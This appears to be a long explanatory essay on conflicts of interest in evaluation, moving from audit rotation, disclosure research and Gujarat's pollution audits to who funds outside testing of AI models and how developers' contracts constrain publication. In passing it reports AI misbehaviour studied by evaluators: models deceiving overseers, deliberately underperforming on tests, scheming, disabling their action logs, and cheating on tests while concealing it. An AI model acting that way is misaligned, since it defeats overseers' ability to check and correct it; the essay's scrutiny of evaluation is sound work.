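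A levy stops one company from punishing an evaluator, but an industry can still do so collectively by lobbying for lower fees. Voluntary schemes are weaker because members can leave, especially if one member is much larger than the rest. If ten charities contribute equally to a pool, one that leaves in anger takes 10% of the budget with it, but if one of them pays 60%, the evaluator will hesitate to criticise it. A compulsory levy largely solves this problem but gives leverage to the government that sets it, which matters when the evaluator reports on government programmes.

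Core funding supports an evaluator's general budget instead of a particular study, and a grant that runs for several years prevents the funder from withdrawing the money during that time. Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust to cover six years. While the money lasts, a decision that Meta dislikes doesn't threaten next year's salaries. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so pressure to avoid such decisions may return as the balance falls. Staggered grants from several funders would help, because the evaluator would never have to renew all its funding at once.

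Mandatory rotation forces a client to change evaluators after a fixed number of years, which reduces what an evaluator can gain by pleasing the client. In the invented example of the firm with a 200,000-a-year contract, softening a report was worth 300,000 because the firm hoped for five more years of work. If rotation leaves it only one more year, softening is worth 30% of 200,000, or 60,000. The expected cost of exposure is still 200,000, so the firm would expect to lose money by softening the report.

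The calculation assumes that only the present client rewards leniency. Gujarat's old system limited an auditor to three years with a plant and still produced false reports, because the plants also chose the next auditor, and a firm known to be lenient could move on to another plant. Rotation therefore does little for independence if clients still choose their evaluators, and it discards what the old evaluator had learned. Three former heads of the US securities regulator spoke in favour of rotating audit firms when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act did not require it.

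### Offices that report to a board

Large organisations often evaluate their own programmes. They can't remove leverage over evaluators on their payroll, but they can decide who holds it. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group judges whether the Bank's projects worked. It reports to the board of executive directors, who represent the Bank's member governments, rather than to the president, who runs the Bank. The board appoints the group's head for a fixed term and approves the group's budget separately from management's. The head normally can't take another staff job at the Bank afterwards.

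These rules undermine the third premise. A manager who dislikes a report can't dismiss the person responsible for it, cut the office's travel budget or hold out the prospect of a promotion. Picciotto prefers such offices to consultants hired by managers. He once ran the World Bank's evaluation office, so he isn't a neutral judge, but managers can drop a consultant without telling the board, which supports his preference.

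The board also has a stake in the findings, which weakens this protection. The World Bank's directors approve its loans, so a report on a failed project may embarrass the same directors who protect the office that wrote it. They may still want to hear about failure more than the project's manager does, because each director answers for hundreds of projects, while the manager's career may depend on one.

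If the head of evaluation serves a five-year term that the board can renew for another five, publishing a report the board dislikes in the fourth year could jeopardize the renewal. A single longer term avoids this problem. The head's job security does little to protect junior evaluators who expect to return to the lending departments, where the people they are now evaluating may become their managers. A protected budget also doesn't guarantee evaluators access to the files they need.

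### Limits on rewards and reprisals

Outside evaluators need other protections because a client can reward or punish them through more than the fee for a report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act restrict what else auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they judge. These limits probably improve the appearance of independence more than the quality of audits, because the average link between consulting fees and audit quality is weak.

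Another rule requires clients to pay before they know the result. Under a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies, issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An agency that has already been paid has less to lose by giving a low grade, though it could still lose the issuer's business on the next bond.

*Cooling-off periods* require a gap between working for an evaluated party and evaluating it, in either order. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends gaps in both directions for people who audit AI companies. A gap before evaluating stops people from judging work they have just done. A gap afterwards makes a job offer less tempting, though often not by much. If a job at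 an evaluated charity would pay an evaluator an extra 50,000 a year for ten years, a one-year wait reduces the total gain from 500,000 to 450,000. A five-year wait would halve it but might also deter good people from becoming evaluators. In a small field, long gaps could leave nobody who both understands the work and is allowed to evaluate it.

*Protection against dismissal.* The Mexico Declaration calls for heads of national audit offices to have security of tenure, and legal immunity in the normal course of their duties. Private arrangements can also provide security of tenure. The Oversight Board's members have contracts with the trust, not with Meta, and ending a member's contract requires the consent of a separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms. In an ordinary evaluation, the contract could list the only grounds for ending it early. It could also tie payment to steps such as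 finishing the fieldwork and delivering the evidence, so that the charity can't withhold the last instalment until it likes the conclusions.

Rules against retaliation work best against sudden acts in the middle of a contract. Non-renewal is much harder to control because someone has to show why the charity acted, and a charity that hires a different firm the next year can say that the new firm was cheaper, which may be true. The better remedy for non-renewal is to take the choice of evaluator away from the charity.

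*Protection against lawsuits.* A small firm has no university to support it in court, as UCSF supported James Kahn. The commissioner or an insurer can agree in advance to pay for the firm's defence, provided that the firm followed its stated method. This condition is necessary because an evaluator who can never be sued has less reason to be careful, and a false report that wells are poisoned could ruin a good charity.

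### Disclosure

Disclosure is by far the most common response to a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it. Disclosure is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to give up a client. In theory, readers who know who paid for a report will allow for bias, and evaluators who expect suspicious readers will be more careful.

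In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. People estimated the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. Disclosing this incentive made the advice more biased, and the people who received it did not discount it enough. The researchers suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the client, and may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. They examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

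A hypothetical case shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the person being warned worse off. Suppose a client has to guess how much money is in a jar that holds $15. If her adviser doesn't disclose his interest, he says $18, and she takes off $1 and guesses $17. If he does disclose it, he says $22, and she takes off $4 and guesses $18. She discounts his advice more after the disclosure, but her guess is $3 too high instead of $2.

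People have trouble correcting for bias even when they try. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes research in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone numbers and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. Their guesses tended towards the sum, even though they knew it was irrelevant. Cain also cites evidence that patients accept that conflicts of interest sway doctors in general, but few can imagine this of their own doctor. A charity's long-standing donors may have the same difficulty with an evaluator they know.

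*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three later experiments in which disclosure worked better. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect and clients learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it helped when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first, as in medicine.

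Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so many of them were plainly lying, and the feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, once a client chose to impose sanctions, the system punished every liar automatically. Some of Sah's medical advisers had no honest excuse for the advice they gave, while her financial advisers did, so having an excuse may explain the difference between the two groups better than profession does. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection is a good one, because an evaluator who calls six broken pumps "awaiting maintenance" is not obviously lying.

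The experiments suggest that disclosure helps when someone can check the advice afterwards but may do harm otherwise. Reputation alone may not prevent that harm. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that competition between advisers may make it unnecessary.

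Disclosure can also harm honest evaluators. In six experiments by Sah and Feiler (2020), people were more eager to change advisers after a disclosure, even when they could see that the advice was excellent. An evaluator who discloses more than the rules require may lose work to one who discloses less, which is a reason to make everyone disclose the same things in the same form.

These studies mostly concern advice to one person about one decision, but evaluation reports have different readers. A foundation officer who reads 50 reports a year may learn how much to discount them. She also doesn't need to worry about offending the evaluator, whereas Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that clients sometimes follow advice they distrust to avoid seeming distrustful. The public is probably more like the participants in the coin-jar experiment.

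### Rechecks and published terms

A recheck is more informative than a disclosure because it tests the report against the facts. Even a modest recheck rate makes repeated falsification risky. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a recheck, and an auditor invents the readings at ten plants, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will be rechecked. Rechecks fail if the second evaluator has the same reasons to be lenient as the first. The engineering colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat held a different kind of certificate and could never be hired as the plants' auditors, so they had no future contracts to protect.

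Publishing the terms of engagement is more useful than stating only that the charity paid. The terms would show who chose the firm, who wrote the questions, who could end the contract, and whether the charity could stop the report. The last fact helps readers decide how far to trust a favourable report. But the terms show only formal powers, not whether an official telephoned five times a day or the firm softened its draft without being asked.

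These safeguards don't help readers who never see the report. Two law students point out in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, that India's 2025 rules create a public register of auditors but no duty to publish their findings. The regulator can still act on an honest audit, but people who live beside an audited plant can't tell whether it did.

### What separation costs

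Some evaluators fear that keeping their distance from funders and evaluated parties makes their reports poorly informed and that nobody will act on them. The default records of issuer-paid rating agencies give this fear some support, since those agencies may have learned more from the companies that paid them.

In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random did not drive plants away. In 2009, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old one, and in 2010 the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The new auditors also had influence, since the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution. But Gujarat is only a partial test, because conditions there were favourable. The law required the audits and allowed the state to cut off a plant's water and electricity if it didn't submit one, and measuring effluent depends more on equipment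 than on trust. An evaluator who wants to know why a programme failed needs staff to talk freely, and a charity that takes part voluntarily can refuse to accept an evaluator it doesn't know.

A report's influence also depends on what the authorities do with it. Under the 2025 rules, a government officer's findings prevail over the auditor's when the two conflict, if the government gives written reasons. This guards against a lenient auditor, but it also lets the government overrule a critical audit of a plant it owns. The law students propose treating the audit as valid unless someone shows an error or a conflict of interest. This would give independent auditors a reason to work carefully and companies a reason to take the audits seriously.

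The objection is strongest against safeguards that keep evaluators away from the people they evaluate, and most of the safeguards here don't. Random assignment, a fixed fee and protection from dismissal take away the evaluated party's control over the evaluator but leave the evaluator free to talk to that party's staff. If somebody else chose and paid the firm, it could still spend a month in the villages with the charity's engineers and learn why each pump had failed. Rotation and long cooling-off periods lose knowledge, so they are harder to justify where few people understand the subject.

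## Who pays for outside assessments of AI models

Most AI developers still choose who may test their unreleased models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company usually either opts in to an outside assessment or commissions and pays for one, and it controls the terms either way. By contrast, the Indian state of Gujarat now chooses the auditor for each polluting factory.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Some evaluators run their own tests before a model's release. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems or deceive the people overseeing it. Others check the developer's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the experiment,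 which few of them had the resources to repeat. Developers also invite specialists to try a model on problems from their own field and score how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice.

Developers still do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. The study links each evaluation to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations recur in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports most of this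 work.

The study found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Funders don't choose grantees at random, so some concentration is expected, and the result doesn't show whether AI evaluation has fewer funders than other small fields. Counting evaluations also gives a quick check the same weight as a month's investigation. More importantly, the map includes only evaluations that developers chose to cite and funding that somebody disclosed. If a developer left an unwelcome outside test out of its system card, the test is missing from the 519. Developers may also fund more of their evaluators than the map shows.

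### Five sources of money

| Source | Example | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | OpenAI's payments to assessors | The developer, by hiring someone else next time |
| API credits | Free use of a developer's models | The developer |
| Philanthropy | Donations to METR | Donors, when a grant ends |
| Government budgets | The UK's AI Security Institute | Ministers and legislators |
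| Venture capital | Apollo Research | Investors, by refusing to invest again, and customers |

OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a good report. But companies don't normally pay auditors by result either, and the worry has always been that auditors will go easy on a client to get the next contract. OpenAI says it pays because assessors need stable funding, which is fair, since a small firm without donors can't work for free. It did not state the amounts or name the assessors who decline, so readers of a system card can't tell who was paid unless the assessor discloses it.

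*API credits* let an evaluator use a developer's models without charge. They are valuable because a thorough test may run a model thousands of times, but the evaluator can't use them to pay staff or test a competitor's model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies funding by whether the funder can withdraw it at will. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant lasts, and a developer's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction is useful during a grant, but it ignores renewal, when a donor may have as much leverage as a company.

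Philanthropy pays for most of the work of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. The European AI Office pays it a small amount for technical help. AI companies also give it what it calls "significant free tokens," which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If METR would otherwise have bought some of those tokens, they are a gift in kind.

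METR could probably survive the loss of a donor. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also cites a report that METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Even if all 35 earned that much, $71 million would pay them for about four years. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR is short of researchers, not money.

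*Government budgets* free evaluators from relying on companies or donors. The UK set up its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, with £100 million so that neutral third parties would assess AI risks, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). In the United States, a draft bill from June 2026 would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. But governments have interests in AI companies too. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, which also describes the bill, senior US officials had reportedly discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies. A government with such stakes would be evaluating products it hoped to profit from.

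A public budget also doesn't guarantee control over the tests. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run the models itself. They also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access had partial independence at most. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests, but it does identify what those teams lacked.

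*Venture capital* gives investors a share of an evaluator's profits. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued that it couldn't meet the demand for safety research as a nonprofit. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, though philanthropy will still support its governance work and some of its research. Vals AI, which publishes comparisons of AI models, is also venture-funded.

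Apollo also sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and its first intended customers are the companies furthest ahead in building or using them, including some whose models it evaluates. This resembles an auditor selling consulting to a company it audits, but the incentive is less clear because Apollo might soften a report to please a customer, while an alarming report could increase demand for its monitoring tools. Apollo has put its product team in a separate arm and reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The board will have two such directors if it grows to six. They can object to a decision, but the other directors can outvote them.

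### Access as a second currency

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs models to test. The developer can therefore reward it with access to an unreleased model. The developer can also refuse it access to the next model, often without breaking a contract or giving a reason.

Developers have less leverage over evaluators after release, when anyone can pay to use the model. They still control early access, versions without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and information about how the company uses the model internally. OpenAI gave some evaluators the first three for GPT-5. Early access matters most when a test is meant to influence the decision to release a model. Versions without safeguards show what a model could do if someone got around its refusals, and the raw reasoning may show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

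Donors cannot buy evaluators the access they need. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, has warned that access constraints are already significant and that tighter security will make them worse. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and that whether it did more of this work would depend partly on companies giving it access.

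METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how access can influence an evaluator that takes no fee. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and confidential information so that it could assess whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller judgements. It let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information, and it had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities.

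This is unusually direct evidence of an influence that surveys seldom detect. METR stands by its conclusions, and some of the softening may have been harmless. It says that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which a careful evaluator might have done anyway. But the softening was biased if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company. The companies' right to withdraw silently is more worrying, because a company with bad results could have left and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed. Donors similarly see only the reviews that charities agree to publish.

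Developers also need evaluators, which gives evaluators some leverage. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have promised outside evaluation, and Anthropic has since given METR staff employee-level access. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. A company that shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report would attract attention, particularly while few organisations can do the work. But a promise to use an outside evaluator doesn't commit the company to any particular one, and as more evaluators enter the field, companies can more easily replace one that wrote a critical report.

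### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company can also fund the test itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* says the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. The best-known dispute over company funding of a test concerned a mathematics benchmark.

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems it had commissioned from mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. That day Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians had not known this when they wrote their problems.

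Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from revealing the funding until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to their statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

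Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a reader in December 2024 couldn't have allowed for that possibility, because almost nobody outside the two organisations knew that OpenAI had the answers. Even without training on a test, a developer that can see it can use it to choose between versions of a model, which somewhat inflates the chosen version's score.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This shows that Epoch was willing to publish an unflattering result about a funder's model, which it could do because it could run the test itself. In December, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report of the score. The lower score doesn't prove that the earlier figure was false, since OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

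Epoch AI's *Support us* page now commits the institute to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. If it had kept this promise in 2024, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part knowing about the sponsorship, and readers would have known to be cautious about the 25% score. The promise doesn't prevent a sponsor from owning the problems. Withholding some of the solutions addresses that more directly, provided the withheld set is large enough to give a reliable score.

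### METR's ties to Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and named METR as an example. Two days later, in a post on X, the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) argued that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check Bass's claims.

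Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders would be much poorer if the company failed. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Bass says that these shares make up most of the assets of their foundation, Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network that supports METR.

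Bass gives the value of the donated stake as $7.7 billion, but that is an upper limit. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't list Anthropic by name. METR's published list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the organisation Good Ventures mainly funds, but the list isn't complete, and money from either could reach METR through a pooled fund. Bass also writes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which METR's account of its funding contradicts.

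Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he did not benefit personally. That answers a charge of greed, but a foundation can still have an interest in its shares rising, since it would have more to give away. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. That distinction matters less if the two organisations make grants together. A commenter quoted by Protos also pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

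METR's published rules partly address the charge. It doesn't take money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It also says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its assessments. But the donation ban, as stated on its funding page, covers AI companies' employees and not their shareholders, even though an investor with billions of dollars in Anthropic has far more at stake than most of those employees.

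If a donor to METR owns Anthropic shares, a critical report on Anthropic could reduce METR's funding by lowering the value of the shares or by displeasing the donor. Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, gives away 5% of their value each year, and sends 1% of that, or $3.85 million, to METR. (The size of the stake is an estimate, and the other figures are invented.) If a critical report reduced Anthropic's value by 10% and the foundation cut all its grants in proportion, METR would lose $385,000 a year. If the foundation ended the grant because it disliked the report, METR would lose all $3.85 million. The share price alone therefore gives METR only a weak reason to be lenient. The risk of losing the whole grant is a stronger reason, but METR would face it with any large donor.

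It is also unclear which findings such a donor would want. Donors who worry about catastrophes from AI may welcome an alarming report about a company they partly own, and the company may welcome it too. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can benefit from somewhat frightening test results, because a model that can scheme or attack computers must also be very capable. This seriously complicates the argument about leverage, which assumes that an interested party wants a favourable report and that everyone knows what one would look like.

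Bass uses the same point against METR, saying that alarm about AI increases both Anthropic's value and the funding for evaluators. He also charges that METR protects Anthropic. Together, these claims make his theory hard to refute, since a mild report looks like protection and an alarming one looks like promotion. A testable version would be that METR is alarming about AI in general but easier on Anthropic than on its competitors. Readers could check this by comparing how METR treats different companies, but METR deliberately avoided inviting such comparisons in its 2026 risk report, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. This also leaves METR with less evidence to defend itself.

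Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on Moskovitz's shares, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The objection about revocation is stronger than Bass's because it concerns a power Anthropic holds directly. It would apply equally to an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic and no donors who own its shares.

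### Shares, jobs and shared beliefs

Owning shares in an evaluated company is the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard if free tokens don't count, but any evaluator that needs a company's permission to access its models depends on that company operationally. Indirect holdings are harder to classify. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. A single benchmark result is unlikely to change the portfolio's value much, so the conflict is small, though an organisation that measures AI progress would look more independent without those stocks.

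Many evaluators have previously worked for AI companies or for organisations that fund evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar links among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, the charity whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that checked on those companies.

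The comparison is a fair test of how independent an evaluator appears, but it treats quite different ties as the same. A company can't dismiss a former employee, and it has no leverage over one who has sold her shares and doesn't want to return. She may still like her old colleagues or be reluctant to criticise work she helped to do. But she could just as well have left because she distrusted the company, and she will know where to look for problems. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave very few people able to do the work. Cooling-off periods and a ban on judging one's own past work seem more proportionate.

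Future employment gives companies more leverage, because they decide whom to hire. Hashim (2026) writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that many outside experts are moving to AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in several related subjects, and he thinks the chance to see the technology from the inside may attract experts even more. METR's high salaries reduce the financial temptation, but METR can't give everyone it employs the access to unreleased models that an AI company can.

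Friendships don't appear in an organisation's accounts. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally count living with or dating someone they audited as a conflict. An organisation can keep staff off assessments where they have such ties, which is easier with several hundred staff than with 35.

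*Shared beliefs* are different because nobody can withdraw them as a punishment. An evaluator who agrees with a donor that advanced AI could be catastrophic doesn't depend on the donor for that opinion. In the terms used for aid evaluations, a belief may threaten impartiality but isn't a loss of independence. Almost anyone qualified to test AI models has views about AI, so a rule against such views would be unworkable.

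Evaluators who share their donors' beliefs can still depend financially on keeping those beliefs. If a few donors support only people who share their outlook, evaluators who change their minds may lose their funding, and those who never agreed may not get any. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical blog post, estimates that Good Ventures has supplied 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, which is a broader field than evaluation. Selective funding can affect what evaluators study even if no donor interferes with a report. Their published findings may all be correct, but they may test thoroughly for the dangers their donors worry about and neglect others, such as discrimination or mistakes in ordinary use.

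Bak-Coleman quotes a question from METR's conflict-of-interest policy that would help with most of these ties. Staff must write down any possible conflicts in full and ask whether, if METR published them, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. This closely follows the accountants' test of appearance. But METR's staff have to imagine the reasonable person, and they may imagine someone who sees their donors and colleagues much as they do. METR could ask people outside its circle to read the conflicts and answer the question.

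## Publication terms in AI evaluation contracts

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI developer may still need the developer's permission to publish. Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they test an unreleased model, and the wording of the agreement determines whether the developer can only point out errors or can stop the report. Readers rarely see that wording, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors in a post that also described its payments to them.

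OpenAI calls the contract excerpts illustrative, and it left some words out. They consist of a publication clause, a confidentiality clause and a list of exceptions. The evaluator is the "Supplier" in the two clauses, but the exceptions refer to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", so the excerpts may come from different contracts. If they do, some evaluators' contracts may contain the clauses without the exceptions.

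### What OpenAI's clauses cover

*Confidential information* includes anything the evaluator learns through its work about OpenAI's business, products or research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The publication clause adds OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using those models. A test result is therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator has it, even if the evaluator wrote the test and paid its own staff to run it. Because the terms are also confidential, an evaluator that stays silent may not be free to explain why. The confidentiality clause excludes information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it got legitimately from someone else.

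The evaluator may use its work for research, academic publication, science or education if the use isn't commercial, it discloses nothing confidential without written permission, and the evaluator first submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". An evaluator that leaves out everything confidential still needs approval. This approval right goes well beyond an accuracy review and closely resembles the clause in Betty Dong's contract that let Boots hold back her thyroid study.

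The non-commercial limit bars an evaluator from selling what it learned through private access, which removes one motive for exaggerating. But the excerpts don't define "commercial", which could matter to a company such as Apollo Research, since an alarming report might help it sell its monitoring tools. The permitted purposes also don't include warning a regulator or talking to a journalist. The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, such as documents a court orders it to hand over, but this exception would not cover a voluntary warning. Even when disclosure is required, the evaluator must try to limit it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

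*Public release* loosens these terms. A model counts as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Under the exceptions, an evaluator may also include results from a generally available version in noncommercial research without OpenAI's approval. This permission covers only the publicly available version, so results from an earlier snapshot, or from a version without safeguards that OpenAI never releases, stay confidential. Confidentiality otherwise ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which have no time limit.

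The publication clause and the exceptions are hard to reconcile if they are in the same contract, because the clause requires approval before any publication, while the exceptions allow some publication without it. In practice, OpenAI seems to follow the exceptions. In a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information public by then.

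### A fault found two weeks before launch

Suppose an evaluator discovers on 1 June that a new model sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions. OpenAI plans to release the model on 15 June. The evaluator can tell OpenAI at once, but what it can tell anyone else depends on what OpenAI does next. The table assumes the contract includes the exceptions. Without them, the evaluator would need approval in every case.

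| Situation | What the evaluator may publish without approval | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not launched the model yet | Nothing | None |
| OpenAI launches the version the evaluator tested | Its results from that version | 15 June |
| OpenAI launches a changed version | Results of new tests on the public version | 15 June, plus the time the tests take |
| OpenAI never releases the model | Nothing until the two-year limit, and nothing then if the finding is a trade secret | About two years later |

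If OpenAI changes the model and the fault disappears, the evaluator can report that the public version passed but not that an earlier one failed. Users are safe from that fault, but they might have wanted to know that OpenAI's own tests missed it. If the fault remains, the evaluator has to find it again. If that takes ten days, people will have used the model without a warning until 25 June. If the evaluator first noticed the fault by reading the model's raw reasoning, it may not be able to repeat the test with ordinary customer access.

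Repeating the test on the public model may also breach the confidentiality clause, which bars an evaluator from using confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI. An evaluator that examines the public model's logs because it already knows from that work what it will find is arguably using confidential information for another purpose. OpenAI may not read the clause so strictly, but a cautious lawyer might.

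The case of the unreleased model is the most worrying, because a developer can use a model internally for months without selling it. METR's 2026 risk report was about the dangers of such use. The two-year limit is also uncertain, because it runs from the disclosure of the information, and the evaluator found this fault itself. OpenAI could also argue that the behaviour of an unreleased model is a trade secret, in which case the limit would never apply.

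These terms do no harm if OpenAI responds to a fault by fixing it or postponing the launch. Early publication might teach people how to exploit the fault, which supports a delay of a few weeks, but the approval right has no end date.

### The stated purpose of review

OpenAI says that it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its approval to those purposes. They list no grounds for refusal, set no deadline for a reply and include no procedure for settling disagreements. The text that OpenAI omitted might include some of these terms, but a company trying to reassure readers would have had good reason to publish them.

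Limiting the review to confidentiality would not be enough, because the contract makes the evaluator's results confidential. OpenAI could still refuse to release a damaging result under a plain reading of the contract. A useful limit would need a narrower definition of confidential information, or a rule against removing a finding because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo has such a rule, according to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

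Review for accuracy has a different problem, because an approval right lets OpenAI insist on its own view of what counts as an error.

The published reports suggest that OpenAI has used its power to approve reports leniently. It approved a METR report describing how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and it lists Apollo's report on its o1 model among the work evaluators published after review. A company that wanted to hide bad news would probably have objected to such reports. A university lawyer once reassured Betty Dong on similar grounds. But readers can't see any report that OpenAI refused to approve, or any that an evaluator never submitted because it expected a refusal.

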